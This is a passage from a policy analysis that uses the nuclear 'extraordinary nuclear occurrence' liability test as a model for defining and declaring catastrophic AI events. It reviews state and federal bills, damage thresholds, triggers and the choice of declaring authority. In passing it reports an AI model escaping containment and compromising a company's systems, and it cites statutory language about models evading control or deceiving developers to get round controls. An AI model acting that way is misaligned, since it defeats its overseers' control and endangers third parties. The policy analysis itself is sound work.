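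Bernthal thought these substitutes created new problems. Churches, cemeteries and sewers have no assessed value for tax. A threshold based on unemployment might discourage people from going back to work. One based on evacuees might make officials more or less willing to declare an emergency, and might encourage evacuees to stay away longer than necessary. He also objected to basing the release test on doses to real people, because investigators would need to know both where the radioactive cloud went and where the people were, and might never know either well enough.

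He had doubts about the injury threshold too. Four people could receive lethal doses without meeting a test that required five.

His own option avoided these problems by using a single measurement of radiation. Studies suggested that ground giving off 10 millirads per hour a few hours after an accident would probably need decontamination, which would cost at least several million dollars. That reading would therefore be evidence of both a substantial release and substantial damage. A second limit, on radiation in the air, covered gases that pass overhead and leave nothing on the ground. A third covered contamination by types of radiation that the other two would miss.

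Any accident in which the containment building failed, except by the core melting through its floor, would exceed the ground limit. No accident would reach the limit if the building held, as it did at Three Mile Island. In practice, Bernthal's test was close to a test of whether the building had failed.

The Commission said in the proposal that Three Mile Island would not have been an ENO under any of the options, so none of them would have helped the Middletown residents. The accident had shown that large losses could occur with little release, but even Asselstine's and Bernthal's options required a larger release than the one that had caused those losses.

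### The withdrawal in 2000

Twenty-seven letters came in, and none of the options drew much support. Ten letters took a position on whether to change the criteria at all. The Illinois Department of Nuclear Safety and the Mississippi State Department of Health were in favor. The other eight letters, representing about 21 organizations, including many utilities, were against. Several opponents argued that the NRC had struggled to apply the test in 1979 only because the accident wasn't serious enough to meet it.

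The NRC then left the proposal alone for fifteen years. In July 2000 a staff paper, *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (Travers, 2000), recommended dropping it. The Commission agreed in October and denied the petition, which it had provisionally granted in part in 1985.

The Commission's main objection to the 5-rem threshold was that it was too low. It was close to the annual limit for nuclear workers, and people exposed to 5 rems would not normally have symptoms. The first reason is a good one, since Congress wanted the waiver to apply only when something exceptional had happened. The second also counts against the existing threshold of 20 rems, because people exposed to that dose wouldn't normally have symptoms either. The 1985 proposal put the onset of radiation sickness at around 100 rads.

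The Commission said that the newer emergency guidance is meant to help officials decide when to start protecting people, which is a different purpose from deciding who should lose their defenses in court. The Atomic Energy Commission used the same reasoning in 1968 to keep the release test separate from ordinary safety limits.

The Commission had also changed its mind about estimating losses and was now confident that experts could do it accurately and in time. As evidence, it cited a study of the social and economic effects of Three Mile Island by the consulting firm Mountain West Research. That study is dated January 1980, three months before the Commission called a finding on damage almost impossible. The Commission added that Congress had known in 1966 that the test would be complicated to apply, and that difficulty was therefore no reason to change it.

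The Commission rejected Bernthal's option on legal grounds. The Act requires it to find both a substantial release and substantial damage, and his single measurement would allow an ENO even where no one expected any loss. Bernthal had argued that the statute also covers damage that "will probably result", and that ground contaminated to his level almost always means expensive damage. He was probably right about a plant surrounded by towns and farms, but the Commission had the better argument about one surrounded by desert. Adding a minimum nearby population to his test might have satisfied the statute, but the Commission didn't consider that.

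The NRC said it had decided the petitioners' main request promptly, in 1980. It attributed the 21-year delay on the other request to limited resources and more urgent rules to write, which had made that request a low priority. In Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), staff member James Riccio spoke of people near the plant "who are now battling cancers", and his colleague Wenonah Hauter called the denial a cynical attempt by "nuclear industry apologists" to deny the consequences of the meltdown.

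In its reply, the group treated the denial as a new ruling on the accident. The NRC had made that ruling twenty years earlier, in 1980, although it admitted that the 1980 decision had never specifically denied the petitioners' request. The group did not address the NRC's reasons for keeping the criteria. It named four other American reactors that had suffered meltdowns, but all four accidents happened before the ENO criteria took effect in December 1968.

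The NRC doesn't seem to have opened another ENO proceeding. Its notice from 2000 discusses only Three Mile Island, and Brown's study counted only one ruling as of 2021. The Energy Department appears never to have opened one.

### Losses without the expected trigger

Drafters of an AI rule could easily repeat the mistake of 1968, because people naturally build a test around the disaster they have in mind. Suppose a frontier developer warns that one of its models may have altered the software that controls drug pumps in several hospitals. The hospitals disconnect the pumps for a week, cancel operations and lose $80 million. Investigators then find that the model changed nothing. If the rule requires both substantial interference by an AI system and substantial losses, the event does not qualify, and the hospitals are in the same position as the business owners around Three Mile Island.

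The ENO criteria count people who could have been exposed to the radiation that escaped, but not radiation that could have escaped and didn't, which is what many evacuees were fleeing. For a declared AI event to cover reasonable precautions, the drafter would have to say that a serious and credible danger can meet the first test even if the worst outcome never happens.

There is a strong argument against letting a credible danger trigger the waivers. According to the NRC's 1979 notice, the ENO threshold exists because insurers feared that a general waiver would expose them to nuisance suits after minor accidents. Under a credible-danger test, a company could lose its defenses over a false alarm, and developers might become slower to issue warnings. Bernthal's worry about officials and evacuees also applies, since a test that counts precautions gives people a reason to take more or fewer of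 them.

A compromise would count only precautions that a public authority had advised, and value them at a standard daily rate, as the 1985 proposal did for lost work. The costs of a family that left on its own initiative would not count toward the threshold, but the family could still use the easier route in court if the authority declared an event.

Congress wrote the test's two-part structure into the Act and left the numbers to the NRC. The NRC could therefore have lowered its thresholds at any time, but it could not have removed the requirement for a substantial release by regulation. For an AI test, Congress could let the declaring authority adjust the structure as well as the numbers. It could also set a deadline for the authority to review both after the first serious case, which the 1966 law did not do.

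## Defining the AI event

The Price-Anderson Act defines an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) in terms that suit a power plant: nuclear material leaves its "intended place of confinement", the amounts are "substantial", and the harm happens "offsite". An AI model has no site boundary, and millions of people use the popular ones on purpose, so a drafter has to find a substitute for each term. A drafter can borrow from several definitions of an AI catastrophe that legislators and researchers have written for other purposes.

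### Definitions that already exist

Three states have enacted almost the same definition. California's came first, in SB 53, which was signed in September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A March 2026 amendment aligned some of its key definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

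The definition in these laws has two parts, like the ENO test. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an online archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

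- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The three state laws make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't cover compensation, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly gives victims no right to sue. The *FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, uses a similar definition. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

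Two proposals tie liability to a threshold, one to increase developers' liability and the other to limit it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published the required safety documents, followed their own protocols, and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. The state Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

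Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) contains the proposal closest to the nuclear model. It recommends strict but capped liability, with compulsory insurance, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Trout set no numbers, but suggested that the criteria might include monetary thresholds, specific technical failures, types of threat, and the people or objects affected.

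| | Status | Purpose | People harmed | Other harm | What the model must have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Safety plans and incident reports | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One of three listed things |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Safety plans, reports and audits | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Nearly the same list, plus help with cyber weapons |
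| SB 3444 | Stalled | Protects developers | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in property | Helped with a weapon, or acted criminally without human intervention |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | Strict liability | 100 killed, or 500 seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing specific |
| Trout | Proposal | Strict, capped liability | No number | No number | Criteria left open |

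A drafter can't copy the state definition word for word, because it describes a risk, and a declaration has to describe something that happened. SB 53's list of reportable incidents does cover actual harm, including harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". But a liability rule that borrowed that phrase would also import the word "foreseeable" from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could then argue that the model's behavior was unforeseeable, so the harm did not qualify, however many people died. The ENO waiver removes a similar argument about carelessness, so the drafter should delete "foreseeable".

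Federal AI law may soon change. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing AI bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

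### What replaces the release

The release test depends on what instruments can measure at a boundary. The closest AI equivalents to a release are a model that acts outside its limits, one that supplies a capability its developer had promised to withhold, and a stolen model. A drafter can also omit a technical trigger.

An AI model has already acted outside its limits. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which Representative Lori Trahan described an OpenAI model "escaping containment and compromising a private company's systems". The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators can often establish an escape like this from computer logs, much as the NRC used radiation readings.

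This trigger is weak because the developer or its customer sets the limits. If a power grid operator let an AI agent switch off any line to save money and the agent blacked out a city, the event would not qualify because the agent stayed within its permissions. Companies could therefore reduce their exposure by granting wider permissions. The state laws partly avoid this problem by using criminal law as an outside standard. But the crimes they list usually require intent, and the laws don't explain how to decide whether a model had any. SB 3444 is broader because it covers conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or negligence.

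For the second trigger, the declaring authority could check whether a developer had followed its own published plan. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. If a developer promised that its model would refuse to help design a pathogen, and the model helped, the authority could find a breach without writing a technical standard. However, the developer that promised the least would then be the least likely to face a declaration.

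Legislators can avoid that problem by listing the forbidden capabilities themselves, but the wording matters. The state laws cover "expert-level" help with certain weapons, while the FRONTIER Act covers help "that is not publicly available". Suppose an attacker gets a model to turn twenty published papers into one working recipe. The help is probably expert-level, but the developer could say that everything in the recipe was public. The developer could make the same argument under the state laws, which exclude information available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Whether twenty scattered papers are substantially similar to one recipe could take a long time to settle.

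Theft is easier to identify, because someone either copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or did not. The FRONTIER Act treats any unauthorized access to the weights as a reportable incident, whereas the state laws require a resulting death or injury. Connecting the theft to the harm is difficult, since a thief might alter the model and pass it on to someone who uses it two years later. A theft trigger also covers only companies that keep their weights secret, because nobody has to steal a published model. The ARCH Act has a separate provision for published weights.

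The ARCH Act has no technical trigger and requires only that an AI model "caused" the harm, so the technical dispute becomes one about causation. The bill covers only frontier AI models, which must be capable of tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and of causing harm on the scale that the bill describes. A model that has caused a catastrophe on that scale evidently meets the second condition. The bill's drafting needs correction, though, because its exemption for customers refers to a "high-capability AI model" without defining the term.

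### Who counts as offsite

The damage test for a nuclear accident counts only injuries and losses outside the plant's site. The natural AI equivalent of people off-site is people who have no contract with the developer or the deployer, the organization that puts the model to use. Trout limits his scheme to harm to third parties, and Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Unlike a business customer, a bystander can't negotiate terms or choose another supplier.

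None of the thresholds in the table has such a limit. Read literally, the ARCH Act would count a billion-dollar fire that a model caused in its own developer's data center.

A test based on contracts would leave out too many people. Someone who dies from an AI-designed virus may have accepted the terms of service for a free chatbot account years earlier. Electricity customers, hospital patients and bank depositors all have contracts with organizations that might deploy a model. In the blackout described above, the test would exclude almost all of the city's losses, because almost everyone there would be a customer of the deployer.

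A better test would be how the harm reached the person. The rule could exclude the developer, the deployer, their employees hurt at work, and people harmed only because they relied on an answer they had requested. Everyone else would count, whatever contracts they had signed. Patients injured by a hospital's AI system would count, but a person who took the wrong dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice would not.

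The drawback of this line is that it excludes serious harm to users, including children. Legislators can deal with that separately. SB 3261, another Illinois bill from 2026, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune. Such cases usually depend on one person's conversations with a chatbot, which a court can examine without an official finding that a disaster has occurred.

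### How much harm is enough

The thresholds look alike but can give different results. Suppose an AI-directed attack on a chemical plant kills 99 people and seriously injures 499. The total of 598 is far more than the state laws or SB 3444 require. Under the ARCH Act, however, the attack falls one death short of the first threshold and one serious injury short of the second, so it would have to qualify through property damage or infrastructure. A drafter could fix this by counting five serious injuries as one death, the ratio implied by the bill's thresholds of 500 serious injuries and 100 deaths. The attack would then count as almost 199 deaths.

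All of these thresholds are far above the nuclear ones. The ENO test can be met with five people in the hospital or $5 million in total losses, and $1 billion is 200 times that dollar figure. The state legislatures chose their figures to identify the worst outcomes that a safety plan should address. A liability threshold should instead mark the point at which ordinary lawsuits stop working well, which may be much lower.

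Payments for the Three Mile Island accident had passed $70 million by 2000. Even if insurers had paid all of that in 1979, it would be worth about $300 million in 2024 prices. The accident would therefore fail a $1 billion damage test, even without a release test. The $80 million hospital shutdown imagined in the previous section would fall much further short. To cover accidents of that size, a drafter would need a threshold closer to $50 million.

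Companies may accept a rule that applies once in a generation more readily than one that applies every few years, and insurers can price it more easily, which favors the higher threshold. But raising the threshold leaves more disaster victims to rely on ordinary law.

The drafter also has to say which losses count. The ARCH Act counts "damage to property", which arguably would not include $2 billion that a model drained from bank accounts. SB 53 covers stolen money better because it counts "damage to, or loss of," property, including intangible property. It is unclear under either whether lost business income counts. The NRC's regulation is more helpful because it lists the kinds of loss that count. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude falls in share value, which is sensible because a large company can lose $1 billion in market value after an accident that hurt nobody.

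The ARCH Act's infrastructure threshold is "significant disruption", with no number, which leaves the same uncertainty as the word "substantial" in the 1966 law. One way to measure disruption would be in person-days, which the NRC's 1985 proposal used for lost work. The proposal valued a day at $100, or about $290 in 2024 dollars. At the 2024 rate, $1 billion equals about 3.4 million person-days. A threshold of 3 million person-days without an essential service would be met if a million people lost electricity for three days. The conversion is crude because a day without power is not worth the same as a day's work, but officials could count the days within a week or two.

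Whatever dollar thresholds are chosen, they should rise with inflation. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of its harm thresholds. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, taking inflation into account, but not the $1 billion threshold. Inflation could erode the dollar thresholds in both, as it has eroded those in the ENO criteria since 1968.

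### Near misses

Trout's definition covers events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. The developer would be liable for harm resulting from the event, so no one could claim for a near miss that caused no harm. Suppose an AI-run attack on computer networks does $40 million of damage before an engineer happens to find a way to stop it, and would have done $20 billion by the next day. Under Trout's definition, the network owners could benefit from strict liability. The argument for this is that the developer created the same danger either way, and the victims' rights should not depend on how lucky everyone else was. The definition might also have covered the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

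The objection is that somebody has to decide how close a near miss came to catastrophe. With an AI model, the authority would have to work out what the model would have done next, perhaps with no reliable way to reproduce the event.

A near-miss rule could also discourage reporting. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a document arguing that a system doesn't threaten national security, and then report within 24 hours any event that weakens one of the document's claims. The proposal draws on rules for nuclear power and aviation, which treat near misses as reportable incidents. Such reports are useful because they reveal problems that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. If a company could also lose its legal defenses because of a report, its lawyers would have good reason to interpret "incident"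 as narrowly as possible.

Legislators have taken different positions on whether reporting rules should cover near misses. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered incidents that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The final version covers theft and loss of control only when they cause death or injury. The only incident it covers without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for theft and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill by a non-lawyer, suggests that any model that breaks out of its testing environment would count.

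A broad definition of an AI event is fine for reports to a regulator. A rule that changes the outcome of lawsuits would be safer if it required large actual losses and counted the cost of reasonable precautions among them. Three Mile Island would then qualify because of its evacuation costs, if the dollar threshold were low enough, and nobody would have to estimate how close the reactor came to a worse accident.

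### Harm that builds up over months

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require harm from "a single incident" but don't define the phrase. If one model extorts money from 200 hospitals over five months, that could be one incident or 200. The ARCH Act avoids the question for deaths and injuries by adding up everything one developer's models cause in any twelve months. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, applies "per event or over any 12-month period" to every threshold, but the bill's property clause refers only to a twelve-month total, and its infrastructure clause mentions no period.

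Adding up unrelated harms makes the threshold depend more on a company's size than on the danger of its product. If a developer's models have a billion users and bad medical advice kills one user in ten million each year, that is 100 deaths, enough to meet the ARCH Act's threshold. A smaller company with ten million users and an equally dangerous model would cause one death.

Gradual harm can still be catastrophic, so a rule that covered only sudden events would miss some of the worst cases. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts risks by their complexity and by how long the response takes. Nuclear accidents count as fairly simple, because investigators can identify the source and the victims, but slow to deal with. AI harms can fall anywhere in this scheme, from an attack on infrastructure to slow damage to a country's information or culture. A declaration procedure is unlikely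 to handle such slow damage, because there is no event to declare.

A middle course is to add harms together when they share a source, such as a single flaw, stolen copy or campaign by one model. The NRC took the same approach to the weeks of releases at Three Mile Island. The 200 extortions would count together, but 100 deaths from unrelated mistakes would not. If all 100 people had died because an update made the model misread the same drug label, the authority could add up their deaths, provided the victims were patients and not users who had asked for the advice.

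A twelve-month limit can leave out some of the losses from a slow harm. A fraud that costs $60 million a month for eighteen months causes $1.08 billion in losses but never more than $720 million in any twelve months. A drafter could lengthen the period, but the determination would come later. Allowing forecasts would help more. The ENO definition covers damage that "will probably result", but the ARCH Act covers only harm that has occurred. With a forecast, the authority would not have to wait for the hundredth death.

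### One test or two

The main argument for a two-part test is that it excludes ordinary failures. Frontier models now write a large amount of software, so a model may have written the faulty line of code that brings down a bank's payment system and causes more than $1 billion in losses. Under a damage-only test, the model's developer could lose its defenses over a familiar kind of software failure, even though the bank should have tested its code. Courts already have rules for such cases, and Congress could improve them without a special regime for disasters. For example, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would create a general federal right to sue over AI systems, which it describes as products. A technical trigger also gives companies and their insurers a list of things to prevent.

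Any list of triggering events will reflect the disasters its drafters had in mind. A model could stay within its limits, help nobody build a weapon, remain in its owner's hands and still cause hundreds of deaths by miscalculating drug doses in thousands of hospitals. The evidence that a trigger was met will also be on the developer's computers. That matters less if the finding is made by a public authority that can demand the records, but its investigation would take time.

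The main argument for a damage-only test is that it avoids the gap that Three Mile Island exposed. Victims and officials can see deaths and losses without inspecting the model, but a dispute over whether it "evaded control" could last for years.

However, removing the trigger alone does not close the gap. In the hospital example, the model had changed nothing, so the developer could argue that its own warning caused the losses. The ARCH Act covers harm "caused by an AI model", so the hospitals might also lose under a damage-only test. Both versions therefore need a clause on precautions, which should apply only if the model actually did something to create the danger, such as breaking into the hospitals' network. Otherwise, a company could lose its defenses because someone misread a log.

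With such a clause, a two-part test has much less of a disadvantage, because an AI trigger need not work like the release test. The AI triggers discussed above depend on what the model did, so they are more like a test of whether the reactor core melted than a test of how much radiation reached the public. A model that broke into the hospitals' network would meet the trigger even if it then changed nothing, and the hospitals' precautions can count toward the damage.

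On balance, the two-part test is better if the declaring authority can add new kinds of failure to the list and quickly get the developer's records. If legislators doubt either, the damage-only test is safer for victims, though it is likely to lead to more arguments about causation.

### An illustrative draft

The draft below is this reference's own illustration, and no legislature or organization has proposed it. Both versions use the ARCH Act's numbers for deaths, injuries and property. The infrastructure figure, the rule for combining deaths with injuries, the common-source rule and the clause on precautions are additions.

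These terms apply to both versions:

1. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations.
2. An "outside person" is any person, company or public body except the developer, the deployer, and employees of either who are hurt at work. Harm to people does not count if they suffered it only because they relied on output that they had requested.
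3. An event includes all harm that comes from the same flaw, the same stolen copy or the same course of conduct.
4. An event meets the "harm test" if, within any twelve months, it has caused or will probably cause outside persons any of the following:
   - 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, or an equivalent combination in which five serious injuries count as one death
   - 3 million person-days without electricity, water, communications, hospital care or another critical service
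   - more than $1 billion, adjusted each year for inflation, in damaged property, stolen or lost money and data, lost use of property, and precautions
5. Precautions count only if a public authority advised them because of something that a frontier model had done. Falls in the value of shares do not count.

Under the two-part version, an event is a declared AI event if the declaring authority finds that it meets the harm test and that, in the course of the event, at least one of the following happened:

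- A frontier model exceeded limits that its developer or deployer had set.
- A frontier model acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or negligence if a person did it.
- A frontier model gave help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that the law or the developer's published safety plan required it to withhold.
- Someone used a frontier model that they or another person had stolen, or had altered without permission.
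- A frontier model failed in another way that the declaring authority had listed in a regulation before the event.

Under the damage-only version, an event is a declared AI event if the declaring authority finds that it meets the harm test and that a frontier model's conduct or output was a substantial cause of the harm. The harm here includes the need for any precautions that count toward the total.

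## Choosing who declares an AI event, how fast, and with what review

The illustrative definition has no effect until somebody applies it to a real event. Congress could give that job to a cabinet secretary, a technical agency, a panel of outside experts or an independent commission, or it could let judges apply the definition in each lawsuit. Government departments and private bodies already make official findings about terrorism, epidemics and cyberattacks, so a drafter can see how most of these arrangements have worked.

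### A cabinet secretary

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) contains the closest existing equivalent of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) finding. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so Congress committed the federal government to paying part of their losses from later attacks. It pays only if the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, certifies an attack as an act of terrorism. The attackers must have meant to coerce the public or the government, and insured property and casualty losses must exceed $5 million. The secretary cannot delegate the decision, and no court may review it.

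The Treasury does not appear to have certified any attack. In April 2013 two brothers set off bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The president called it an act of terrorism, but the Treasury secretary neither certified it nor announced a refusal. The claims that counted seem to have fallen short of the $5 million threshold, partly because health insurance, which paid for much of the treatment, is outside the program.

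Certification might have hurt some of the victims. Many business policies excluded "certified" acts of terrorism unless the owner had paid extra to cover them. Businesses near the finish line without that coverage could still claim because nobody had certified the attack. Certification would have given their insurers a reason to refuse, and it would not have released any federal money, which in 2013 required insured losses of more than $100 million.

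A declared AI event could have the same side effect. More than 60 insurance groups filed in 2026 to exclude AI losses from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. If a hospital's policy excludes harm caused by AI, an official finding that a frontier model caused the harm would help the insurer refuse to pay. Patients could then have an easier case against a hospital with no coverage for their claims. A drafter could prevent this by forbidding insurers to cite a declaration as grounds for refusing a claim.

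The secretary of health and human services can issue a declaration that restricts injury lawsuits instead of making them easier to win. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act), the secretary can declare that a disease or other threat is, or may become, a public health emergency. The declaration protects those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs and devices against the threat from nearly all lawsuits over injuries. An injured person can sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Others can apply to a government fund, normally within a year. By 2025 the fund had paid only a few dozen of the more than 13,000 people who had applied over COVID-19 products.

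The secretary of health and human services issued the COVID-19 declaration under the PREP Act in March 2020 and applied it from February 4. The secretary could move that quickly because the Act accepts a credible risk of an emergency, without requiring investigators to measure any harm. The same official who decides whether injured people can sue the companies must also consider the value of encouraging those companies to develop the products. Courts cannot review the declaration.

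The PREP Act is a warning for AI legislators because a power to remove developers' defenses could easily become a power to protect developers. Suppose a secretary wanted frontier developers to use their models to defend power grids during a cyberattack. The developers might ask for immunity first. A drafter who wants the declaring authority used only to help victims should say so in the statute.

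### A technical agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the federal government's AI testing body. Its staff know how to test models for dangerous abilities, which would help with the part of the draft rule that concerns a model's conduct. They have less experience adding up deaths, lost business and days without power. CAISI has mostly worked with developers by agreement, and an agency that depends on companies' cooperation has a reason not to accuse them. Congress would have to give CAISI the power to demand records.

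NIST has had that power over building collapses since 2002. The National Construction Safety Team Act lets it subpoena records and witnesses, and keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. NIST reported on the Twin Towers about three years after its investigation began, and on a third building, 7 World Trade Center, after about six. A declaring authority should need less time, because it would only have to establish that one of the listed things had happened, whereas NIST had to explain why the buildings fell. Reconstructing what an AI agent did across several companies' computers could still take months.

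### A panel of experts

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a private British nonprofit set up in February 2025, grades cyberattacks from 0 to 5 by their cost and the number of UK organizations they affect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion One Year* (2026).

A technical committee assigns the grade. Its chair, Ciaran Martin, used to run the government's National Cyber Security Centre, and its members include professors from Oxford and Durham and a former director general of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre considers an event if it could cost more than £100 million, it affects several organizations and there is enough information to assess it, according to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber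 Events Now Assessed on Severity*.

The Centre graded two events in 2025 and does not appear to have graded any in 2026. It treated the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one event, partly because one group claimed responsibility for both, and put it in Category 2 with losses of £270 million to £440 million, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. An attack in late August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) graded it Category 3, with an estimated loss of £1.9 billion and more than 5,000 organizations affected.

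The second grading shows how much an expert panel can do without legal powers. The Centre used public accounts, supplier data and conversations with people in the industry, and acknowledged that some of what it heard was anecdotal. It estimated that each week without production cost the carmaker's UK operations £108 million, so the five-week stoppage accounts for about £540 million of the total. Much of the rest depended on suppliers and on a recovery that had barely begun, during which the Centre assumed output would rise in a straight line until early January 2026.

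These assumptions could have been some way off without changing the grade, because the whole estimated range, £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, lies inside Category 3, which runs from £1 billion to £5 billion. A legal threshold leaves less room for error. If a law had set a single cutoff at £350 million, the estimated range for the two retailers would have included amounts above and below it.

The grading took more than seven weeks. The Centre aims for 30 days, though techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* said that assessments in 2025 might take longer. The Centre could not compel Jaguar Land Rover to explain the attack. It noted that fewer technical details than usual had come out, and it could not tell whether the attack had reached the equipment that runs the factories. A panel judging an AI event would have the same problem getting a developer's records, which the draft rule depends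 on.

A Cyber Monitoring Centre grade does not change anyone's legal rights, so companies have little reason to contest it. If grades did change legal rights, companies would object to how the Centre is funded. According to RUSI's *Recording*, the insurance industry set up the Centre, and Insurance Insider's *Cyber Monitoring Centre launches with Martin as technical committee chair* names CFC, a specialist insurer, as its funder. CFC added AI coverage to seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. If a similar panel judged AI events, its backers might have to pay claims that its findings had made easier to win. US courts are wary of laws that give private bodies binding power over other people, so a public agency would probably have to adopt the panel's findings.

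The Centre plans to open a US version in 2027, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* encourages American policymakers to copy the model. An American center could give a declaring authority an early estimate of losses, even if it had no power to declare an event itself.

### Officials with a stake in the answer

Conflicts of interest have been part of the ENO rule from the start. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power when it wrote the criteria in 1968. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because of that double role, and gave its regulatory role to the NRC. The secretary of energy still has a similar conflict when deciding on accidents at weapons sites, because the department hires, supervises and indemnifies the contractors there. An ENO finding would make it easier for victims to win claims that the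 government would have to pay.

The NRC does not pay claims, but it licenses the plants, so declaring an ENO would mean announcing that a plant it had approved had caused a disaster. This probably didn't affect the Three Mile Island decision, because even exaggerated dose estimates fell far below the thresholds. In a closer case, nobody could be sure that it hadn't influenced the decision.

AI officials would have conflicts of interest that could favor or hurt a developer. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. The Defense Department agreed in 2025 to pay four frontier developers up to $200 million each, so the government could be a customer of the company whose model caused the harm, or could have been running the model itself. An administration may also be hostile to a developer. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls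 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A developer on bad terms with the White House would have reason to fear a cabinet secretary's finding.

An independent commission with members from both parties and fixed terms is the traditional way to limit such pressure. That protection has weakened. President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, before his term ended. A drafter can add protections that don't depend on job security, such as requiring the authority to publish its evidence and reasons and barring members with financial ties to a developer.

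A commission that only declares AI events would also have little to do. The NRC has ruled on one accident since 1968, and the Treasury appears to have certified nothing since 2002. Members would therefore need practice before their first real case. The Cyber Monitoring Centre spent 2024 assessing events before it began publishing grades, and the commission could likewise spend its first year applying the test to past incidents, then continue with a few each year.

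| Who decides | Expertise | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet secretary | Borrowed from agencies | Depends on powers in the statute | Weak, since the president can dismiss the secretary | Weeks if willing, but may never decide |
| CAISI | Strong on models, weaker on losses | Mostly by agreement, unless Congress adds powers | Limited, as part of the Commerce Department | Months or longer |
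| Expert or insurers' panel | Strong on losses | Only what others volunteer | Free of government, but may depend on insurers | About two months in Britain |
| Independent commission | Can hire for both | Strong with subpoena power | Better than a department, but no longer secure | 13 months at Three Mile Island |
| Court in each case | Comes from the parties' paid experts | Strong once a lawsuit is under way | Strong | Usually years |

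A small independent board that can demand records and borrow CAISI's engineers looks like the best choice. Its weak point is speed, which Congress can address by setting deadlines and ensuring that a missed deadline doesn't count against victims.

### The case for no declaration

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act has no declaring authority, so the court decides whether the harm reached the bill's threshold. The bill classifies the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category for which the common law already imposes strict liability. Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm can sue, alone or as part of a class, within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

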